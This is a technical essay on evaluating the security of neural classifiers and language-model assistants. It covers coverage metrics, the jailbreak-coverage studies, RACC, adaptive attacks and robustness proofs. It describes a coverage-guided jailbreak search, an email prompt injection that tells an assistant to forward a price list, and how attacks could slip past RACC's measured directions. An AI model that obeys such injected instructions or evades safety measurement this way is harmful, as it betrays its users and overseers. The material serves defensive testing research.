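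Like any test plan based on ordinary use, this measure gives little weight to rare inputs that an attacker may favour. If English HTML messages make up 70 percent of the mail and English PDFs 20 percent, one test of each gives 90 percent coverage. If Japanese scans make up one message in 10,000, testing one adds only 0.01 percentage points.

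## Whether coverage scores track real vulnerabilities

A coverage score for the gateway's phishing classifier is useful for security only if it tracks the classifier's weaknesses. It should rise when new tests reveal a new weakness and stay the same when they do not. The score also has to track weaknesses when the test suites being compared are the same size.

Suite size matters because larger suites tend to have higher coverage and expose more failures. Suppose every test message has a 1 percent chance of exposing a failure, whichever neurons it activates. A suite of 100 messages will expose about one failure and a suite of 1,000 about ten. The larger suite will usually have higher neuron coverage too, so coverage and failures will rise together. Among suites of 1,000 messages, however, coverage would not help predict the number of failures.

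The tester also needs to count weaknesses rather than failures. If ten phishing messages get through because the classifier ignores scanned images, they count as one weakness. In their work on test diversity, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped misclassified images with similar features and similar errors, and counted each group as one fault. The number of groups is only an estimate of the number of faults, since similar images can fail for different reasons, but counting every failure would give a suite a higher score for triggering the same fault repeatedly.

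### Evidence from image classifiers

In the original study of neuron coverage by Pei and colleagues, the 10,000 MNIST test images activated between 57.7 and 83.6 percent of the neurons, depending on the network. But the ordinary test files for their malware detectors activated 100 percent. A tester who stopped at full neuron coverage would have stopped before trying any disguised malicious files.

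Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, explain why coverage works better for ordinary programs than for neural networks. Inputs that cover the same part of a program tend to be homogeneous, meaning that either all cause an error or none does, so one test can stand for the rest. High coverage also forces the tests to be diverse enough to reach rare cases. A neural network has no obvious parts, such as branches, that would make inputs homogeneous.

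Early evidence suggested that coverage of sections of a neuron's range does not track real vulnerabilities. Measures that count such internal parts are called *structural coverage*. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports, from a preliminary exploration, that adversarial examples were spread throughout the space into which these measures divide a network's behaviour, while natural inputs were sparse. A tester may therefore mark a section as done after a harmless message covers it, even though it also contains successful attacks.

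Dong, Liu and colleagues ran a much larger study in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 14 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each, which produced 75 more networks. For all 100 networks they calculated 25 metrics, including eight coverage measures and two kinds of robustness measure, the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates a distance within which no change to an input alters the network's answer, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

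Dong and colleagues compared the measures using Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The τ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER robustness score was between −0.16 and −0.29. If there are no ties, a τ of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage is less robust in 64.5 percent of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR10.

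The company has one classifier and wants to know which of several test suites tests it best, a question these correlations only partly answer. Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network trained on a given dataset, so they controlled for the number of tests but compared networks rather than suites. An excellent suite could reveal many weaknesses in a fragile network, but the network would stay fragile until someone fixed them.

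The retraining experiment by Dong and colleagues comes closer to testing whether coverage tracks real vulnerabilities. If tests that raise coverage also reveal weaknesses, we might expect retraining on those tests to make the network more robust. They found no positive correlation between the gain in coverage and the gain in robustness. They suggest that retraining may produce a rather different network, whereas fixing a bug usually leaves the rest of a program unchanged. The results also varied between types of network, so a company cannot assume that they apply to a phishing classifier.

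In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that test suites generated to raise neuron coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural inputs and favoured some predicted classes over others. This is stronger evidence against using neuron coverage as a target than against using it to measure a suite built for other reasons. Hong Zhu's result on stricter criteria makes the same distinction for ordinary programs.

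A replication has partly confirmed a related finding. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier comparison of coverage-driven test generators with gradient-based attacks and confirmed that the coverage-driven methods were less effective. However, retraining on examples from the attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had found, so those methods were still finding problems that the attacks missed.

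### The trouble with adversarial examples as proof

Much of the evidence for coverage comes from experiments in which researchers measure the coverage of an ordinary test set, add adversarial examples and show that the score rises. According to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, most coverage studies rely on adversarial inputs for validation.

Using adversarial examples to show that coverage tracks vulnerabilities is nearly circular, because these examples often produce unusual neuron outputs, which many coverage measures count. A rise in coverage confirms that the inputs are unusual to the network, but not that the measure distinguishes weaknesses from harmless oddities. Adding 500 disguised phishing messages to a phishing classifier's test suite might raise boundary coverage, but adding 500 messages of random characters, all of which the classifier handles correctly, might raise it just as much.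 A fair experiment needs to compare the two additions, using equal numbers of messages.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether coverage correlates with faults on natural inputs, using four datasets and five networks, and found no correlation. They also cite earlier studies in which coverage correlated with misclassified inputs when the test set included adversarial examples, but not when it contained only natural inputs.

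A coverage measure that rises for any adversarial input cannot show a security tester which attacks are still untried. A thousand examples from one attack method may raise it considerably while leaving other methods untested. The tester might argue, with some justification, that adversarial inputs are what matter and that the measure's failure on natural ones is therefore irrelevant, but this problem would remain.

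The test generator DeepXplore searches for inputs that make networks disagree and also raise coverage, so the errors it finds may be due to the search for disagreement and not to coverage. Running the same search for the same time without the coverage term would test this.

### Replies from the defenders

Some researchers have answered these criticisms by designing a better measure. Yuan and colleagues listed eight design requirements and proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC), one of the whole-layer measures. They claimed that NLC was the first measure to meet all eight and that it performed strongly in experiments.

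*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) disputes whether NLC is a coverage criterion. Its value has no upper limit, so there is no full score to reach. It also depends on the order of the tests, and adding tests can lower it, which violates one of Weyuker's axioms. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adding paraphrased prompts to a language model's test suite lowered the suite's NLC by 3.9 percent.

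The 2026 review also questions the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues ranked test suites in advance, then checked whether NLC reproduced the ranking. The result is only as good as that ranking, which the review calls ad hoc. A tester might still use NLC to compare suites of the same size run in the same order, but cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

Others defend coverage measures as partial views. Yan et al. (2020) found that structural and non-structural measures complement each other and identified situations in which each is useful. This fits Yang and colleagues' result that different methods find different defects. It supports using several measures to look for gaps, but incomplete measures are still incomplete when they agree.

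Aghababaeyan and colleagues proposed replacing coverage with input diversity. Geometric diversity, their volume-based measure, correlated positively with the number of faults found and took less computing time than coverage. Among the alternatives to coverage for image classifiers, it has the best support on natural inputs. But the correlation may be partly a result of the method. The researchers used image features both to calculate diversity and to group errors into faults, so a suite with varied features may reach more groups for that reason alone. Their evidence also comes from images and has little bearing on attackers who craft an input to look ordinary.

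### Coverage under jailbreak attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce output its owner has tried to restrict. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined how such prompts affect coverage. The study used four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters (learned weights).

Many of the older measures were impractical at this scale, mainly because they need the training data. Storing the models' internal values took 5.2 terabytes for only 8,000 queries, which Zhou and colleagues estimate to be 0.0002 percent of the training data. That left five measures. Memory and computation are still a concern in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), which compares how much of each the criteria need before selecting feasible ones to evaluate.

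Zhou and colleagues started with a suite of 1,500 ordinary queries and added either 500 paraphrases of those queries or 500 jailbreaks. In a third version, they replaced 500 of the ordinary queries with jailbreaks, keeping the size at 1,500. The table gives the average percentage change in each score for the models' attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text.

| Measure | Paraphrases added | Jailbreaks added | Jailbreaks replacing ordinary queries |
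|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.5 | 17.4 | 5.6 |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0 | 33.0 | −0.3 |
| TensorFuzz clusters | 24.1 | 45.9 | 15.9 |
| NLC | 2.8 | 44.0 | 41.0 |

The last column shows why suite size matters. On Llama 2, one of the four models, the 1,500 original queries produced 1,500 different top-k patterns. Adding 500 queries of any kind could then raise the count by up to a third, and paraphrases and jailbreaks both raised it by nearly that much. As with images on VGG-19, the measure was just a count of inputs, and jailbreaks no longer raised it when suite size was held constant.

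Neuron coverage did better, and Zhou and colleagues judged it and top-k coverage relatively effective, partly because both behaved consistently across models. TensorFuzz was inconsistent. When jailbreaks replaced ordinary queries, its cluster count rose by 61.5 percent on the smallest model but fell by 7 percent on Llama 2. Neuron coverage results still depend on which layers are measured. In the multilayer perceptron layers, the models' other main kind, the same replacement lowered the average score by 0.5 percent.

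It is less clear that neuron coverage was responding to the vulnerability. Two of the models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training, so jailbreaks had no trained refusals to overcome. Replacing ordinary queries with jailbreaks still raised their neuron coverage by 5 and 18 percent respectively, and Pythia-12B's increase was the largest of the four models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions may contribute to the increase. A useful control would put harmless requests into the same templates.

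The scores also don't measure what the model does after it reads the query. Zhou and colleagues found the clearest differences at the query's last token (a word or part of one), before the model began to answer. If the model picks its words partly by chance, a prompt may succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same coverage.

Zhou and colleagues also used coverage to search for attacks on Llama 2. In each of five rounds, another model rewrote a set of jailbreaks, and the search kept the versions that raised coverage most. The fifth round produced 32 successful prompts, compared with 12 when the search kept versions at random. Both searches generated 250 prompts in total. This was a preliminary experiment on one model, but it is good evidence that coverage can help testers find attacks, even if they cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

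### A score built from harmful prompts

Wei and colleagues argue that most neurons in a language model have little to do with safety, so counting them all adds noise. Their method, RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria), measures coverage only along directions derived from harmful prompts. Other criteria for language models, such as AcTracer and LeCov, concern truthfulness.

RACC starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across the categories of harm in a benchmark. The tester runs each prompt through the model and records the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Wei and colleagues used layers 15 to 18, near the middle of the models, and averaged the final scores across them.

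The next step is principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which the calibration prompts' hidden states vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. RACC keeps the first 64 directions. If h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ the average over the calibration set and vⱼ the jth direction, the prompt's activation in that direction is

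fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Six criteria then turn these activations into obligations.

| Criterion | Obligations in each layer | When a test prompt meets one |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | 64 directions | Its activation in that direction exceeds 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage | 64 directions | The direction is among its two strongest |
| Feature intensity coverage | 10 intervals for each direction | Its activation falls in that interval |
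| Semantic cluster coverage | 32 clusters of calibration prompts | That cluster's centre is the nearest |
| Pairwise concept coverage | 2,016 pairs of directions | Both activations exceed 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | 32 clusters | That cluster's centre is the nearest but more than 8 away |

Suppose there are three directions instead of 64, and two prompts have the activations (6, 3, 0) and (1, 3, 7). Safety feature coverage is 2/3, because neither prompt exceeds 5 in the second direction. Pairwise coverage is also 2/3, because neither prompt combines the first direction with the third.

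A tester who implements RACC should check how the code treats negative activations. Wei and colleagues describe the activation as a magnitude, but their formula keeps the sign. The sign of a direction found by principal component analysis is arbitrary, and a rule that counts only positive values depends on it. Taking the absolute value removes this dependence.

### How RACC performed

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. They built base suites of harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and the toxic part of OR-Bench, then added equal numbers of different kinds of prompt. The table gives the mean change in percent for the six RACC criteria and for the five neuron-level measures that Zhou and colleagues used.

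| Prompts added | SORRY-Bench, RACC | SORRY-Bench, neuron-level | OR-Bench, RACC | OR-Bench, neuron-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.82 | 8.75 | 11.02 | 7.90 |
| Paraphrases | 1.74 | 7.77 | 6.74 | 21.65 |
| Benign prompts | 0.76 | 21.56 | 2.68 | 43.26 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67 | 9.60 | 17.89 | 12.89 |

Benign prompts raised the neuron-level score more than twice as much as successful jailbreaks did on SORRY-Bench, and more than three times as much on OR-Bench. The rise came mainly from measures such as top-k patterns. Neuron coverage was already about 99 percent on SORRY-Bench and barely changed.

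Zhou and colleagues found that adding jailbreaks to a suite of harmless queries raised the scores. Wei and colleagues started with harmful prompts and found that adding harmless ones raised the scores even more. The simplest explanation is that neuron-level scores rise with any prompt unlike the rest of the suite. Suite size does not explain the increase, because replacing harmful prompts with benign ones at constant size still raised the neuron-level mean by 16.8 percent on SORRY-Bench, while the RACC mean fell by 4.9 percent.

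RACC scores also rose with the variety of the prompts. Among suites of 100 prompts from OR-Bench, the mean RACC score was 52 percent higher for suites that spanned ten categories of harm than for suites that spanned two, while the mean neuron-level score was only 1 percent higher. Another experiment used the scores to filter out paraphrases and benign prompts, which made up half of a pool of candidates. After selecting half the batches, RACC achieved a valid ratio of 0.70 on SORRY-Bench and the neuron-level measures achieved 0.25, which is worse than the 0.50 or so that random selection would achieve.

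The evidence that RACC detects successful attacks is weaker. On SORRY-Bench, adding successful jailbreaks raised safety feature coverage by 5.01 percent, compared with 5.18 percent for adding ordinary prompts. This result is not visible in the mean of all six criteria.

Wei and colleagues also varied the settings of each criterion on Vicuna. Across the two benchmarks, jailbreaks raised coverage less than ordinary extra prompts in 29 of the 36 combinations of criterion and fixed setting, equally in three and more in only four. On this model, new harmful topics therefore raised coverage more reliably than successful attacks did. These results contradict Wei and colleagues' claim that jailbreaks consistently raised coverage more than ordinary extra prompts.

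### What the calibration prompts leave out

The way RACC finds its directions may explain this. All 100 calibration prompts are harmful, so the analysis finds how harmful prompts differ from one another, not what separates them from harmless prompts or what separates refused prompts from those the model obeys. Wei and colleagues examined five of the directions on Vicuna and found topics such as workplace harassment, violence and self-harm. A model may refuse or obey requests on any of these topics.

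In one example, the prompt that most increased pairwise coverage asked how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions together and so met 276 obligations, but an honest answer would harm nobody. The benchmark labels the prompt toxic, and RACC inherits such errors.

The calibration prompts also come from the same benchmarks as the tests, although no prompt appears in both sets. Wei and colleagues divided OR-Bench's ten categories into five pairs and calibrated RACC on one pair at a time. Test suites from other categories scored on average 25 percent lower than suites from the calibrated pair with the same number of prompts and categories. Wei and colleagues present this as proof that RACC measures the intended concepts. The result also means that RACC undervalues tests of harms missing from the calibration set.

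This could exclude the most important attacks on the gateway's assistant. For example, an email may contain a hidden instruction to forward the latest price list to an outside address. The wording resembles an ordinary office request, and the harm comes from who wrote it and where the file goes. The calibration prompts, by contrast, ask openly for harmful content. RACC is designed to give little credit to prompts that look benign, so a successful injection might add little to the coverage score.

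The company could instead calibrate RACC on examples of prompt injection. It would then have to show that the new directions respond to injected instructions and not just to mentions of files and forwarding, so it should check the calibration set against genuine requests on the same subjects. Even then, the set could contain only attacks that someone had thought of.

An attacker does not have to use the directions that RACC measures. Hidden states in this version of Llama 2 contain 4,096 numbers, so 64 directions leave 4,032 perpendicular to them. If w is any change to the hidden state that is perpendicular to all 64, then

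vⱼ · (h(x) + w − μ) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

for every j. The change leaves every RACC score for that layer as it was, but later layers receive a different hidden state and may produce a different answer. Not every such change corresponds to a prompt that someone could write, and Wei and colleagues did not test attackers who tried to avoid the measured directions. But a jailbreak that works by making a harmful request look harmless to the model might well reduce its activations in those directions. RACC would then give the least credit to the attacks that hide best.

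The method of Wei and colleagues also requires access to a model's hidden states, which a company cannot read when a supplier hosts the model. They tested no model larger than a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, and say it is still unclear whether the method works on much larger models.

### Choosing tests or certifying them

Testers can reasonably use coverage and diversity scores to choose tests. If the company has 10,000 candidate prompts and time to judge the answers to 500, RACC can help it avoid paraphrases and spread the tests across known kinds of harm. Coverage can also guide a search for new attacks. In both cases, a score that tracks vulnerabilities poorly wastes some effort, but the tester still judges each attack by what the assistant did.

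A network's internal values can also reduce the number of labels needed to measure ordinary accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues used the outputs of the last hidden layer to select a small but representative sample of inputs for people to label. On several image classifiers, this required about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

A simpler version of the idea, sampling separately from groups of inputs, shows where the saving comes from. Suppose the classifier is right on 99 percent of a group that makes up nine-tenths of the mail, and on 40 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 93.1 percent. The variance of a single random result is 0.931 × 0.069, or about 0.064. If the tester samples each group in proportion to its size, only the variance within groups matters:

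0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 × 0.60 ≈ 0.033

This is about half as much, so 103 labelled messages give the same precision as 200 chosen at random. However, the result estimates accuracy on ordinary mail, not security.

None of these studies justifies using a coverage score to certify that security testing is complete. Neuron-level scores can rise when testers add harmless tests to the suite. RACC largely avoids this problem, but its test obligations come from a list of known harms, so a suite that meets them all can still miss attacks outside the list. None of the studies establishes a score above which undiscovered vulnerabilities become rare.

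A low score can still be informative because the tester can look at the calibration prompts in the RACC clusters that the suite missed and decide whether the assistant needs tests of that kind. A company that reports such a score should also give the number of tests, the calibration set and the result of adding the same number of harmless prompts. It should not use the score in its stop rule as evidence that no successful attack remains.

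## Strong attacks and proofs of robustness

A coverage score describes which inputs testers have tried. To learn how robust the gateway's phishing classifier is, a tester can attack it or try to prove that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Both methods help measure the classifier's *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change within a stated limit.

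The exact robust accuracy is usually unknown because there are too many possible changes to try them all, but attacks and proofs can bound it. A successful attack shows that an input is not robust, so the share of inputs that survive every attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy. The share of inputs proved robust, known as *certified accuracy*, is a lower limit. Inputs that survive every attack but have no proof may or may not be robust.

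### The bracket on one dataset

Researchers often measure both the upper and lower bounds on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. A common limit on the attacker's changes is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest single part. The attacker may change every number by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under attack. In April 2026 its best network at this limit scored 73.71 percent. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, June 2026) compared the leading methods for proving robustness. SortNet, a network whose design restricts how fast its output can change, had the highest certified accuracy, at 40.39 percent. The paper's own network reached 35.84 percent, the best result for a conventional design.

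The table gives percentages for CIFAR10 at 8/255. Each bracket applies to a single network. Because 73.71 and 40.39 belong to different networks, subtracting one from the other does not give the gap.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's leader | 93.68 | 73.71 | None reported | Up to 73.71 |
| SortNet | 54.84 | Not reported | 40.39 | Unknown |
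| Teacher network of Melis and colleagues | 73.55 | 41.99 | About 0 | About 42 |
| Student network of Melis and colleagues | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 0.85 |
| Small provable network from 2020, on RobustBench | 44.73 | 32.64 | 32.24 | 0.40 |

Of CIFAR10's 10,000 test photographs, 3,584 have a robustness proof for the student network, 6,331 are either misclassified already or fall to an attack, and only 85 remain unsettled. The student learned to imitate the teacher under attack, but its training, unlike the teacher's, also rewarded it for being easy to verify. Melis and colleagues tried to verify the teacher on ten photographs, and the program settled none of them within 1,000 seconds each, so "about 0" is a rough estimate. It doesn't show that the teacher is fragile, since the teacher's true robust accuracy could be close to 42 percent.

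Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are sometimes equal. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), both were 39.5 percent for one network on 200 photographs, at the smaller limit of 2/255. Further testing within that limit cannot find failures on any more of those photographs.

A classifier can have a narrow bracket and still be inaccurate. The student network misclassifies almost half of the unaltered photographs, while RobustBench's leader misclassifies about 6 percent. A company that chose its phishing classifier by certified accuracy alone might buy one that attackers could evade with ordinary phishing messages.

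Published certified figures are probably also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same images they use for the final score (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate images, the results were always worse. They also found that the most widely used family of methods has made only marginal progress at 8/255 since it began, so these methods are unlikely to raise the lower limit quickly.

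### How to tell that an attack is weak

An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Most strong attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without making the model safer. Suppose the company rounds the classifier's phishing score to one decimal place. Tiny changes to the numbers that represent a message now almost never change the score, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. But a phishing message that scored 0.1 before the company added rounding still scores 0.1, so the classifier still misses it.

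In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that many newly published defences had this kind of flaw, and broke most of the ones they examined. In 2019 Carlini and other researchers published a guide to evaluating defences, with checks that can expose a weak attack.

A tester can check an attack by giving it a larger budget. Every change that a limit of 8/255 allows is also within 16/255, so an attack that succeeds less often at the larger limit has searched badly. With no limit, success should reach 100 percent, because the attack could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. On the rounded phishing score, a gradient attack would probably stall well below 100 percent, which would tell the tester that something was wrong. For email, this check tests only the search program. Without a limit, the program should be able to turn a phishing message into a newsletter,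 even though the result would no longer deceive anyone.

A tester should also compare white-box attacks with black-box ones. An attacker with the model's weights can always ignore them, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. If random word swaps beat the gradient attack, the gradient attack is at fault. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, screens models for this problem before the main tests, with a discrepancy threshold of 0.15. The sign of the difference seems more informative than its size, since any clear advantage for the black-box attack means the white-box attack has missed something.

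The most important check is that the tester adapted the attack to the defence. An adaptive attack on the rounded classifier would follow the gradient of the score before rounding. If the company instead strips invisible characters from messages, a test that relies on invisible characters shows only that the stripping works. The tester has to try changes that stripping doesn't remove, such as different wording.

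AutoAttack (2020) made it harder for a defence to appear robust because of a weak evaluation. It runs a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks that need little tuning, and RobustBench uses it as the standard test. But a fixed set cannot be adapted to every defence, so the RobustBench leaderboard also records lower robust accuracy found by other attacks. The table shows four cases, in percent.

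| Defence | Score without the defence | Score with it under AutoAttack | Score with it under the best known attack | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to one network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 | Gradient attack with a smooth stand-in for the defence |
| MeanSparse, added to RobustBench's leader | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | The same |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 | Attack built on the original network |
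| k-Winners-Take-All | Not listed | 18.50 | 7.40 | One run of a gradient attack and 30 of a black-box attack |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, which hinders gradient-based attacks. When an attack used a smooth approximation of this step to calculate the gradient, both scores fell below those of the undefended networks. The neural ODE defence also seemed to add almost five points but actually lowered the score by more than two. Anyone who relied on AutoAttack alone would have concluded that all three additions made the networks safer.

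In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated published defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and found that defences that had looked strong could fail against attacks adapted to them.

An attack can pass every check and still be weak, because the checks catch only known mistakes. A better attack may still exist, so the survival rate stays an upper limit on robustness however many attacks the tester adds.

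### Local and global robustness

A proof needs an exact statement of what it proves. A classifier is *locally robust* at an input x if it gives the same answer for every x′ within a distance δ:

D(x′) = D(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

Here D(x) is the classifier's answer and ‖ ‖ is the chosen measure of distance. Certified accuracy counts the test inputs at which the classifier is both correct and locally robust.

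*Global robustness* concerns all inputs at once. Dong and colleagues use a definition based on the numerical output, which may differ by at most ε for any two inputs no more than δ apart. The definition cannot instead require the same answer for every such pair, because any classifier that gives two different answers has a border between them, and inputs on either side can be arbitrarily close. ETSI warns that checking global robustness can be infeasible for large networks with many inputs. Nearly all the proofs that follow are local.

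### Exact verification and bound propagation

To prove local robustness, a program looks for the worst case within the limit. If s_y is the score of the correct class and sᵢ the score of another class, it needs the minimum of

s_y(x′) − sᵢ(x′)

over every allowed x′ and every wrong class i. The classifier is robust at that input if the minimum is above zero. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, which means that all known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

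Bound propagation avoids the exact answer. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, the program starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose a single input x lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons a and b both output x. The margin between the scores of the correct and wrong class is

0.5 + a − b

The margin is always 0.5 because a and b are equal. But interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent values between 0 and 1, so it can only place the margin between −0.5 and 1.5, which doesn't prove robustness.

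Splitting the range of x into quarters makes the proof succeed. If x lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so do a and b, and their difference is between −0.25 and 0.25. The margin is then at least 0.25. The same bound holds in the other three quarters. This method is called branch and bound. Another remedy is to track how each neuron depends on the input, as linear bound propagation does. Then a and b cancel out, and the proof needs no splitting.

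Halving the range of every number in a CIFAR10 photograph gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces, which is too many to check. Verifiers for larger networks therefore split on neurons, treating the cases where a neuron is active and inactive separately. Thirty neurons that could be active or inactive still give about a billion combinations, though good bounds can rule out many at once. A verifier is *complete* if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample given enough time, and *incomplete* if it may return "unknown".

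Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying a set of CIFAR10 networks trained with one method, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and led to the same conclusions about which networks were best. A tester with a modest budget can therefore start with a short limit and extend it only for inputs that matter.

### What the verification competition shows

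The best public comparison of verifiers is an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Second was Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant over two months.

The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, though some of the problems may not have been solved. The largest network, an image classifier, came with 18 properties to check and an average of 20 minutes for each. Two vision transformers, whose design resembles that of language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The malware classifiers had up to 1.5 million, so exact methods may be feasible for a small phishing classifier, but they are nowhere near feasible for an assistant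 with billions of parameters.

Verifiers, like the solvers that check rules, can be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Some entries also report results that are not strict proofs. For example, SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and may then declare a property safe, although its developers acknowledge that such verdicts are unsound. A company buying a verification report should ask whether its verdicts are proofs.

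Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to respect the input limits exactly, though they still accept that borderline cases may depend on the software that runs the network. A proof for the gateway with a margin of 0.0000001 therefore gives little assurance.

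### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can handle much larger networks because it never looks inside them. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the winning answer with probability p, the smoothed answer cannot change within a radius of

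σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius is an ordinary straight-line distance, which mathematicians call the ℓ2 norm. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of answers. Moving the input by a distance r also moves its cloud of noisy copies by r. The winning answer loses most if a flat border separates it from the other answers and the cloud moves straight towards that border. Its probability then falls from p to

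Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

With the numbers above, a move of 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5. Beyond that distance, another answer could become the most probable.

The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate carries a small chance of error. The sample size also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.993. For σ = 0.5, this certifies a radius of about 1.23, and a larger radius would need more copies.

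VNN-COMP has no results for smoothing, because its tools verify a network as it stands, whereas smoothing produces a new classifier. But *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose images are far larger than CIFAR10's. The paper also attributes part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack to the proof itself, which doesn't factor in how smoothly a particular network behaves. Some of the inputs without a proof are therefore probably robust.

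The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so if the company installs the original to save time, it has no proof for the system in use. With smoothing, the gateway might have to classify every message 1,000 times. Noise also can't sensibly be added to letters, so the company would have to add it to the numbers that represent the words, and a distance between those numbers has no clear meaning for someone reading the message.

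### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant L limits how much a network can magnify a change to its input:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

where f(x) is the list of class scores. For straight-line distance, the constant of a layer's weights is their *spectral norm*, the most that the layer can stretch any change. The usual step that turns negative sums into zero never increases a distance. Three layers with a spectral norm of 2 can therefore magnify a change by at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

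Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 2. To close it, an attacker can push one score down and another up. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the overall change in the scores, and hence by at most 8√2 times the change in the input. No change smaller than

2 / (8√2) ≈ 0.18

can close the margin, so this is the certified radius.

The example contradicts ETSI's remark that the Lipschitz constant "is in general independent of the number of layers" and depends mainly on the weights. A fourth layer with a norm of 2 would double the bound to 16 and halve the radius to about 0.09. ETSI's report draws on the work of Dong and colleagues, who calculate the constant of a plain network as the product of its layers' constants. Depth makes no difference to the bound if every layer has a norm of exactly 1. Designers of Lipschitz networks often try to ensure this, but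 ordinary training does not produce such layers.

The product can also be far higher than the true constant. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and sets the second to zero, and the next layer doubles the second and sets the first to zero. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but the output is always zero, so the true constant is zero. For deep networks without special training, this overestimate can make the certified radius too small to be useful.

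The norm must also match the one used to limit the attacker. ETSI and Dong et al. give a formula for a fully connected layer that sums the absolute weights into each neuron and takes the largest sum. This is correct for ℓ∞ but not for straight-line distance. For a neuron with 100 weights of 0.1, the formula gives a constant of 10, but the constant for straight-line distance is 1.

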